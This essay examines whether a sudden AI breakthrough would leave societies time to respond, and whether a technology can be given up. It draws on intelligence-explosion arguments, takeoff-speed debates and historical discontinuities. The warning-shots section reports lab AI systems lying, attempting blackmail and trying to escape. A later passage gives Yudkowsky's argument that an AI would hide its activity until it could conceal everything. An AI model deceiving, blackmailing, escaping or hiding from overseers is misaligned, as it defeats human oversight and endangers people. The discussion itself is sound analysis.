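# Would a sudden AI breakthrough leave time to react, and can a new technology be given up?

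## What it means to have time to react, and to give up a technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to take human thought, such as writing programs or answering questions. Its abilities have grown quickly since about 2020. Some people who build it expect *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many of them also think such a system could do enormous harm, either through misuse or because nobody can control it. If AI took a sudden leap, would people have time to respond? And if they decided the technology was too dangerous, could they hold it back or give it up, when any company or country that carried on might gain a great advantage?

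In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that people could not be shielded from the most dangerous future technologies, so the only realistic course was "relinquishment", meaning not to develop them. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, examines whether anything like Joy's proposal has ever worked. The usual objection to relinquishment is that military and commercial rivals will race to develop any powerful technology, and that anyone who stops leaves the work to someone less careful.

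### How AI systems get better

A present-day AI system is built around a *model*, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than rules written by a programmer. *Training* sets those numbers. It has two stages, which Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), distinguishes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a score for each attempt is used to adjust the numbers towards whatever worked. Models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants in this second stage. An *agent* is a model that has tools, such as the ability to run programs, and pursues a goal through many steps.

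Developers can improve the next model by using more *compute*, the processing power that training takes, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. They can also find better methods that reach the same ability with less compute, which is called *algorithmic progress*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, multiplies the two gains together. If a company trains its new model with three times as much compute as the last one, and its researchers have meanwhile halved the compute that any given result requires, the new model is as good as one trained by the old methods on six times the compute. Finding better methods takes compute as well, because researchers have to test their ideas. The difference between compute and methods matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to restrain AI, because inspectors can count chips, but people can memorize a method and take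 it elsewhere.

If AI does the work of finding better methods, each model can help build a more capable successor, which then does the same. This is called *recursive self-improvement*. The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The main dispute about how long it would last is whether recursive self-improvement would keep speeding up, in an "intelligence explosion".

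At the end of 2026 a handful of companies build the leading AI systems, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These systems work as agents for hours at a time, writing and running code and handing parts of a job to other agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measures their progress by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that its models can finish: about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. The systems also do much of the work of making their successors. In May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, although people still chose the goals. By September, Anthropic was crediting Claude with leading about a quarter of its research and development, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. METR,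 a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, spent eleven weeks between August and October studying whether AI was speeding up that work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to AI help. The estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

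A doubled pace is still not a *breakthrough*, if that word means an advance that quickly raises AI's abilities far beyond what the earlier trend would predict. Identifying a breakthrough therefore requires knowing the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for example, fitted several trend lines, some straight and some bending upwards, to past scores on four measures of ability, then checked which line best predicted scores left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. The steeper the expected trend, the larger a jump must be to count as a surprise, but even without surprises, a steep trend may advance too fast for people to keep up.

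### Warning time and response time

Let *W*, the warning time, be the time between the first evidence that could justify action and the point after which action no longer works. Let *R*, the response time, be the time people need to notice the evidence, agree on what to do, and carry it out:

R = R(notice) + R(decide) + R(carry out)

There is time to react only if W is greater than R.

W begins when the evidence exists, even if only one company has seen it. It ends when action stops working, which may be well before any harm occurs. If someone publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so the last chance to act is just before publication, even if the first disaster comes a year later.

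An invented case shows how much depends on R. Suppose a company's tests reveal that AI will soon be able to shut down power stations, and that eighteen months later a model with this ability is free to download. In one country the company keeps its test results private, and officials need six months to learn of them. Parliament takes ten months to pass a law, and setting up an inspectorate takes another eight. R is 24 months, and the country is half a year late. A second country already obliges companies to report such results within a month. Its law is on the books and needs only two months of confirmation to take effect, and its inspectors, already in post, need five months to do their work. There R is 8 months, with ten to spare. Now let AI move at half that speed, or at twice that speed:

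| | Slower AI (W = 36 months) | AI as described (W = 18 months) | Faster AI (W = 9 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared country (R = 24 months) | 12 months to spare | 6 months late | 15 months late |
| Prepared country (R = 8 months) | 28 months to spare | 10 months to spare | 1 month to spare |

In the middle column, both countries face the same AI, but only one has time to react. So we can't tell from a forecast of "fast" or "slow" AI whether there will be time without also estimating how quickly people can act. Preparation also has limits. If the speed of AI doubles again, reducing W to four and a half months, neither country can react in time.

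The example simplifies in two ways. The stages of a response can overlap, since a government can hire inspectors while it is still debating the law, so their sum is an upper limit on how long the response takes. Also, nobody knows W beforehand, so people have to guess the deadline when they decide how much to prepare.

Events at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that even noticing a breakthrough can be difficult. The company had already written an early-warning threshold for the risks of automating its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay probably did no harm, but sixteen weeks would be a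 large part of a short W.

People who look at the same evidence can also disagree about whether a company has crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic's policy has a further threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It is met, roughly, when progress runs at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, read the published findings and concluded that the company had already crossed it.

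Outsiders are even further behind. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The company's unreleased models make that argument untenable. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. For the public, then, part of R is the time it takes for evidence to leave the company.

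### What giving up a technology can mean

*Restraint* is any decision to delay, limit, forgo or abandon a technology that people could pursue. A technology can also go unused without such a decision. Weavers worked for some five thousand years without the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up a loom, because nobody had thought of it before 1733. Electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and lost it largely because buyers came to prefer petrol. Neither case involved restraint, but Maas's Verfassungsblog essay includes both in its survey of candidates. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in all and warns that many need much more analysis before they can be counted as successes.

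Real restraint takes several forms. People can decide never to build a technology. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. People can also delay a technology, which is the aim of a *moratorium*, an agreed and usually temporary halt. They can limit some uses and allow others, as states did with a treaty that ended the military weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era but still let farmers seed clouds for rain. Or they can give up a technology they already have and use, which is called *renunciation*. The best-known possible example is Japan's restriction of firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, though historians dispute how far it went, and Maas classifies it as a delay.

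Declining to build a technology, renouncing it, limiting its uses and delaying it require different things of people, so success at one does not show that another is feasible. A weapon that nobody has built has no factories, no trained users and no owners who stand to lose money. Declining to build it requires little sacrifice, and it is often unclear whether it would have worked. Renunciation means taking something useful away from those who rely on it, and the knowledge of how to make it survives. A limit on certain uses lets people keep the technology, so the limit lasts only as long as others can tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. A delay meant to gain time can succeed even if it ends on schedule, but it does not prove that people can refuse a technology for good.

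AI falls between these forms. Few proposals ask people to give up the systems they use today; most would stop companies from building much more capable ones. This resembles declining to build, the easier form, except that AI is already profitable. The Verfassungsblog essay observes that past restraint was easier where a technology promised no profit until the end of a long and uncertain development, whereas AI has paid for itself at each step. The chips that serve current customers can also train future models. A halt would therefore in practice limit how companies use equipment they already own, and it would need *verification*, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

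### How the two questions depend on each other

Restraint depends on verification, which takes time to build. Anthropic argues that a worthwhile pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to confirm that the others had stopped. Its example of working verification is the treaty that removed intermediate-range nuclear missiles from the American and Soviet arsenals, and it notes that such arrangements took decades to build. If verification for AI also took decades, the response time R would be longer than any plausible warning time W. So if the warning is likely to be short, people have to do most of the work of restraint before it arrives, while the evidence is still weak and the expense is hard to justify.

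If restraint is impossible, warning still has some value, but only for defence and adaptation. In the spring of 2026, an Anthropic project used a new model to search important software for security flaws and found more than ten thousand serious ones within weeks. This help did not require anyone to stop developing AI. But the difficulty shifted from finding the flaws to repairing them quickly enough, which in the terms used here is a long R(carry out).

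Restraint can also lengthen W, since a halt that holds postpones the point of no return. How much a pause sacrifices affects R. When a pause sacrifices little and is easy to reverse, a false alarm does little damage, so people can act on thin evidence. They will wait for stronger evidence if pausing means giving up a lead over a rival, and that wait adds to R. A single company could pause tomorrow without anyone's agreement, but Anthropic expects that this would do little more than change which company is in front.

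## The view that a breakthrough would leave too little time

People who expect too little warning claim that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it will improve faster than governments can respond. They also claim that the evidence that appears before then will not persuade people to act. Their argument needs both claims, because if people acted on early evidence, they could have a long time to react even if the takeoff itself lasted only a few days.

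### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how this might happen. He imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times more to reach that of a human baby, and then a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They teach this last machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than it ever had, which is what Good meant by "explosive".

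The best-known version came three years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
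3. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
4. Machine intelligence would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Many quotations leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes it. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

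Good's dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the earlier essay and predicted a machine by 2000 in the 1965 paper. But the rest of the argument can still hold if step 1 comes true late, because it concerns what happens after the machine exists. Good also considered that machines might reach a limit and remain useful mainly for looking things up, translating and composing uninspired poetry. He thought it "odds on" that there is no such limit.

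Step 2 is true by definition, but it is less useful than it looks because real AI systems are uneven. They are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a machine could transform the world without ever meeting Good's definition. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) revises the step so that the argument needs only one ability that systems can use to build successors with even more of it. Programming is a plausible candidate. Other abilities then grow to the extent that they are correlated with programming ability, which is more likely for science than for wisdom. On this version, the process could begin well before AI beats people at everything.

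Most of the dispute is about step 3. Chalmers calls its hidden assumption the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the improvement halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

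Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that falling returns are normal because researchers find the easy ideas first. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In computer chips, the productivity of research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. But chips kept improving at the same rate throughout, because companies added enough money and people to offset this decline. AI that does research would also add to the effort, and could do so much faster than universities can train engineers. Falling returns would therefore slow an intelligence explosion but not rule it out. Much depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

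Thorstad also objects that rapid growth often stops. A famous model published in 1960 predicted that the world's population would reach infinity by 2026, when it is in fact about eight billion. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a critique of later work in Good's tradition, compares AI to machine tools. People used machine tools to make more precise ones, which soon surpassed anything a human hand could do, until they ran into physical limits. Chalmers accepts that intelligence has physical limits too but thinks it unlikely that the human brain is anywhere near them. If he is right, growth could still go dangerously far before it stops.

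Even if all four steps hold, they do not determine how long the process takes. Forty-nine generations would take about half a century at one a year, but less than a year at one a week. Chalmers gets a short timescale by adding the premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains.

### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) measures the takeoff from when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult in intellect to when it vastly exceeds all of humanity combined. He distinguishes three speeds of takeoff by what people could do in the time available.

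| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different approaches in turn, train new experts, negotiate treaties and design ways to enforce them |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply the laws, institutions and security systems they already have, with little time to analyse the situation or build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Carry out plans they made beforehand, if they notice anything at all |

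The value of early preparation depends on the speed of the takeoff. Bostrom expects that in a slow takeoff, better solutions would make most early preparations obsolete. In a fast one, people would have only the preparations they had already made. In a moderate takeoff, a small group could keep its progress secret for months, but a government whose intelligence services were watching for this could take over the project or shut it down.

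Bostrom concedes that nothing in history resembles a fast or moderate takeoff. The Industrial Revolution took decades at least. He nevertheless thinks a slow takeoff improbable, and explains why with a simple relation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Effort should rise as AI nears human level, first because investors become interested and then because the AI starts contributing. Eventually the AI does most of the work of improving itself, a point Bostrom calls the *crossover*. He also expects recalcitrance to be low around that time. A human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet, its owners could buy it far more hardware, or a single missing idea might have been all that was holding it back.

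Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, found this case weak. If reading the internet makes an AI much better, its developers will surely have had it read the internet long before it reaches human level. They will have bought the hardware by then too. Grace was right about reading, at least, since developers now have models read the internet at the very start, in pretraining. That leaves the AI's own contribution as the main reason to expect an explosion, and Grace used Google to show how small such a contribution can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their time searching, the company would save only 0.05% of its working time, too little for anyone to notice the feedback.

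Claude is credited with leading a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Leading that work is not the same as causing a quarter of the improvement, so the figure does not locate the crossover. But it makes Grace's comparison with an ordinary company harder to defend.

The fast takeoff has the least support of Bostrom's three speeds. Training a leading model takes weeks at least, so a takeoff within hours would have to come from improvements that need no new training. The pessimistic view does not depend on a takeoff that fast. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and people would face a series of decisions that are hard to reverse, with no time for slow trial and error. A country that takes two years to respond would struggle to keep up at that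 pace.

### The missing fire alarm

A moderate takeoff would still be manageable if governments started early. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that governments will not start early. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

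People who would sit and look at smoke coming from under a door get up when they hear a fire alarm, even though most alarms are false and the smoke is stronger evidence of fire. Yudkowsky thinks this is because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving. He predicts that nothing short of a working AGI will let people act on AI without that risk.

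Part of his evidence is that experts have been badly wrong about how close an invention was. The cases are real, although each is a little less tidy than the essay makes it:

- **Wilbur Wright** told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. The story comes from Wright's own speech in Paris in 1908, and he was recalling his mood after a disappointing season of glider tests.
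- **Enrico Fermi**, in Yudkowsky's telling, was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran the first one. The physicist Leo Szilard, who was there, remembered Fermi calling the possibility remote and, when asked what that meant, saying ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.
- **Ernest Rutherford** dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. Yudkowsky has him talking about fission, which nobody discovered until 1938. Rutherford had in mind the laborious business of bombarding atoms with particles, and he was right that it would never pay.

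Yudkowsky also chose these cases because the inventions came sooner than expected. Other forecasts put inventions too early, including Good's and one of Yudkowsky's own. Chalmers records that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a "singularity" would come by 2021, and later marked the article obsolete. These mistakes are consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. He claims only that "I can't see how to do it" feels the same to an expert whether the answer is fifty years away or two, not that inventions always arrive sooner than expected.

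Szilard is a harder case for him. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction soon after reading about Rutherford's speech, and in October 1939 a letter he had drafted and Albert Einstein had signed reached President Roosevelt. This was three years before Fermi's reactor and almost six before Hiroshima. So people can act on disputed evidence, with no alarm, if they take a ten per cent chance seriously, although the American government eventually responded to the warning by building the bomb.

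Yudkowsky also argues that AI in particular should be hard to see coming. The people with the best ideas determine when a breakthrough happens, while everyone else judges from their own knowledge. Researchers also judge by how difficult their work is today, although tools improve so quickly that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier. At a conference, he asked a panel of prominent researchers, who agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one of their examples was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. AI scored 50 to 60% on them at the time. Language models passed 90% in 2019, shortly after the two years were up.

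Yudkowsky argues that the evidence won't necessarily get clearer as AGI approaches, because people can explain away any achievement. Before 1997, some people thought that a computer able to beat the world chess champion would have to be close to general intelligence. When a computer did so in 1997, the natural conclusion was that chess needs less intelligence than people had supposed. Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI laboratories to keep ridiculing talk of extinction until the very end.

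He was wrong on that last point. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Talking about the danger became respectable, at least in those circles, well before anyone had a machine that everybody would call an AGI. But people still did not agree on what the signs meant or whether the time to act had come. Anthropic and Cotra disagreed even about whether the company had crossed a threshold it had written itself.

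### The smoke experiment

The psychological evidence behind the fire alarm essay is an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke into the room through a wall vent. They stopped the trial if nobody had reported the smoke after six minutes.

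| Who was in the room | Trials | Trials in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Three students, no actors | 8 | 3 (38%) |

If three students had each behaved as they would have alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98% of trials. The presence of other people clearly affected how they responded.

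Yudkowsky reports these results correctly, but his explanation goes beyond them. He thinks people in such a room hold back because they fear looking foolish, not because they doubt that there is a fire. But in interviews with Latané and Darley, the students who had done nothing said they had decided there was no fire and had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour. They may have said this to save face. If they meant it, though, their neighbours' calm had changed what they believed as well as what they dared to do, and permission to leave would not have been enough to make them go.

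Later research supports the effect within limits. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that people help less when others are present, but the effect shrinks when the emergency is clearly dangerous. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten, and help was more likely when more people were around. Ambiguous signs seem to produce much more of the inaction that Latané and Darley saw than obvious danger does. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, since he expects the signs of AGI to stay ambiguous.

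Governments, however, differ from the students in the waiting room, who were strangers with six minutes to decide and no duty to act. Governments have years, and they employ people to watch for dangers. The comparison fits best for experts and officials who judge a danger partly by how worried their colleagues seem, which lengthens R(notice) and R(decide). But embarrassment is only one reason governments and companies fail to act. A company that is certain of the danger may still carry on because it expects a rival to do so, and an alarm would not remove that motive.

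Yudkowsky offers a way to tell these reasons apart. He asks whether you would happily support a policy if everyone agreed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and that the policy was the right response. If you would, he argues, uncertainty about the date is not what holds you back now. This is a good test for an individual, but a government could support the policy because agreement is comfortable or because its rivals would be cooperating, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

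### Warning shots that nobody uses

Perhaps an accident could convince people of the danger where argument can't. A *warning shot* is an alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the same institute, argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In an online supplement to the book, *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), they advise against counting on such incidents.

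They expect the early signs to be easy to dismiss. In laboratory tests, AI systems have already lied, attempted blackmail and tried to escape from the computers they ran on. Around 2010, people said that the world would take notice if an AI ever did such things. But the systems did them only some of the time, in contrived situations, and people dismissed the results. The next attempt will be a little more competent and will no longer be news. The harm also doesn't grow in proportion to the ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not do a tenth of the damage a superintelligence would.

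People's indifference to harmless laboratory results is weak evidence of how they would respond to real deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a hostile superintelligence would leave no survivors, so any disaster people can learn from must come from a weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against the next attack.

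Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Experts still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone should have ended research that makes viruses more dangerous, a field with few researchers and, in their view, negligible benefits. Most of that research was still going on in August 2025. They acknowledge that the United States was by then inclined to stop funding it, so the warning had some effect. But the effect came slowly, and the dispute over the virus's origin had made the subject more political.

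Some warnings do lead to improvements. Investigators study every airliner crash in detail, and fatal accidents now happen less than once in twenty million flight hours. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced its probable causes, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares use these cases to explain why they expect AI to go differently. They say the Apollo engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, whereas an AI company faced with strange behaviour cannot find the faulty component, so it retrains the model until the behaviour is rare.

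That contrast is persuasive about repairing AI but much less so about stopping it. A government can forbid the next model without knowing why the last one misbehaved. But according to Yudkowsky and Soares, it does need a policy that somebody has already prepared. They point to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to do that and now had an excuse. They suggest that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way if people in several governments had the ban ready.

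## The view that change would be gradual enough to answer

Many people who expect AI to become very powerful still think there will be time to respond. Some think it will improve in steps small enough for everyone to see where it is heading. Others think organisations will need years to put it to use, however quickly it improves. Companies that build AI often argue that releasing each system prepares society for the next one. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

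### Small steps

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that a single project could produce an intelligence explosion. He argues that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that each task requires its own methods and knowledge. Better AI would therefore have to come from thousands of innovations, which many firms would make and sell to one another. One project could get far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined.

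Gradual change in Hanson's sense could still be dramatic. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later statement in which he expects a transition of about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the world economy might double every few months. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that it is probably too early to work on AI risk. That argument made sense only if powerful AI was still far off, and it now looks wrong. Language models also learned translation, programming and much else from the same training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every ability needs its own long series of inventions. But the leading companies have stayed close to one another in capability, as Hanson would have predicted.

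Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave the argument its best-known form in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He defined a takeoff as slow if the world's economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would mean growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

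Christiano's reason is economic. Anyone who can build an extremely powerful AI could have built a slightly weaker one a little earlier, and it would still have been worth a fortune. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much for an AI that would transform the world but not take it over, and enjoyed six months of enormous profits. Competition for such profits would lead companies to build these intermediate systems, so by the time anyone had an overwhelmingly powerful one, other companies and governments would already be using systems almost as good. He thinks recursive self-improvement would also be gradual, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI would arrive before AI that is excellent at it.

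If Christiano is right, people would see the danger before it became extreme. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that people could then test systems slightly below human level, correct their mistakes and persuade governments to act. Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The history of the world economy mostly supports him. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The only apparent cases came before 3000 BC, a period for which estimates of output are little better than guesses. But world output combines everything people produce, so it can grow smoothly even when a single technology advances suddenly.

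### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts also studied individual technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covered 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. The researchers picked technologies that seemed likely to have advanced in sudden jumps, and offered rewards for suggestions.

The researchers measured a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose the best machine five years ago produced 600 units, and the record had been rising by two units a year. A new machine produces 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. They recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

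They found 63 events that put some measure at least ten years ahead, but only ten that produced a large jump from a clear trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten, including these six:

| Event | What changed |
|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph (1858) | A short message crossed in hours instead of more than a week |
| Paris Gun (First World War) | A shell rose about 25 miles, when the previous record was about one |
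| First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919) | The crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner's |
| Nuclear weapons (1945) | Explosive power went from about twice that of the same weight of TNT to about 4,500 times |
| First intercontinental missile (1957) | Moscow to New York went from about 14 hours to 24 minutes |
| A new superconductor (1987) | The highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance rose to over 90 degrees above absolute zero, from around 30 the year before |

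The other four were an Egyptian pyramid, a second telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. The *Great Eastern* was some 400 years early if shipbuilders expected steady exponential growth. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and by that trend the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Whether it counts as a breakthrough depends on which trend people expected to continue, and the same is true of AI.

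About a third of the trends contained a large, clear jump, and such jumps accounted for 14% of the average trend's total progress. AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound because the researchers went looking for jumps. Much of the data is unreliable, though Grace would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten events.

So large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. Neither of the two AI trends in the sample, chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more, although the image data covered only two years of earlier progress. But ten years is a very coarse measure for AI, because smaller jumps could also leave people too little time to react. The study did not count a chess program that came four years ahead of the trend in 2008. In the earlier example of two countries, the prepared one had ten months to spare, so a jump of just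 one year's progress would have made it two months late.

### Gradual progress that crosses a threshold

Transatlantic flight shows how small steps can add up to a jump. Aeroplanes improved year by year after 1903, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic travel until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By the time they could, in 1919, they were already much faster than ships. Missiles followed the same pattern. Grace thinks anyone comparing the trends for rockets and aircraft could have predicted the jump of 1957.

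Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about such thresholds in an online exchange. Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker AI will come before any powerful one, but denies that it will have a proportionate effect or come early enough to help. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started, it almost worked, but this was no use as a warning.

He applies the comparison to self-improvement. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. If each split causes 0.999 more on average, a chain that begins with one split dies out after about a thousand in total. At 1.001, the reaction keeps growing, and after ten thousand rounds it is about 22,000 times as strong. A tiny change in the design makes the difference between a reaction that dies out and an explosion. Alexander doubts that the comparison fits, since AI research has no obvious equivalent of neutrons escaping, and programmers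 already use AI to speed up their work a little. The reactor also supports Christiano's view more than it seems to, because Fermi's team had warning. They knew what to measure and where the threshold was, so they could measure the neutrons as they added each layer and work out beforehand roughly when the reaction would sustain itself.

Nobody has that knowledge for AI. In a comment that Alexander quotes, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that language models had improved smoothly on a standard measure of how well they predict text, but that nobody could have told from the measure what score would make them useful. Christiano replied that the sceptics should name a measure they care about, such as the number of jobs AI does or the money it earns, and he would predict gradual change in that too.

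Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden jump is the human brain, which is built much like a chimpanzee's but can design nuclear power stations. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for engineering ability, whereas AI companies are trying to make useful machines and will not leave an easy improvement unused for years. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department. When the company finally sets one up, sales soar overnight, but only because it had strangely overlooked the need for one.

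This is a good answer for abilities that companies want to sell. It is much weaker for those they are not trying to produce, such as hiding what an AI is doing from the people who run it, so AI could become dangerous suddenly even if it became useful gradually. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would wait while it could conceal only 95% of its activity and act once it could conceal everything, so its behaviour would change abruptly even if its ability grew steadily. Christiano grants in his essay that features nobody is optimizing often change rapidly. In the AI Impacts data, too, features of products that were not their main purpose, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other measures.

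Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a forecast that would separate their views, because both expect fairly steady progress until shortly before a takeoff. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky gives AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Christiano gives it 8%. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. This result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast, which is modest evidence for his view. But according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and both models failed on the sixth. More notably, both men had thought a medal unlikely, so Christiano underestimated the speed of progress even though he expected it to be smooth.

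### How long "slow" lasts

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano estimated that around the time AI matches human researchers, it would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful. He also said that once AI has doubled the pace of AI research, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Those intervals would never total more than twelve months, so five more doublings would take less than a year and leave research running at 64 times its original speed. Something would presumably slow the process before then, but no step in it is a sudden leap. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled on well-defined tasks, but that finding concerns one company, and Christiano meant the whole field.

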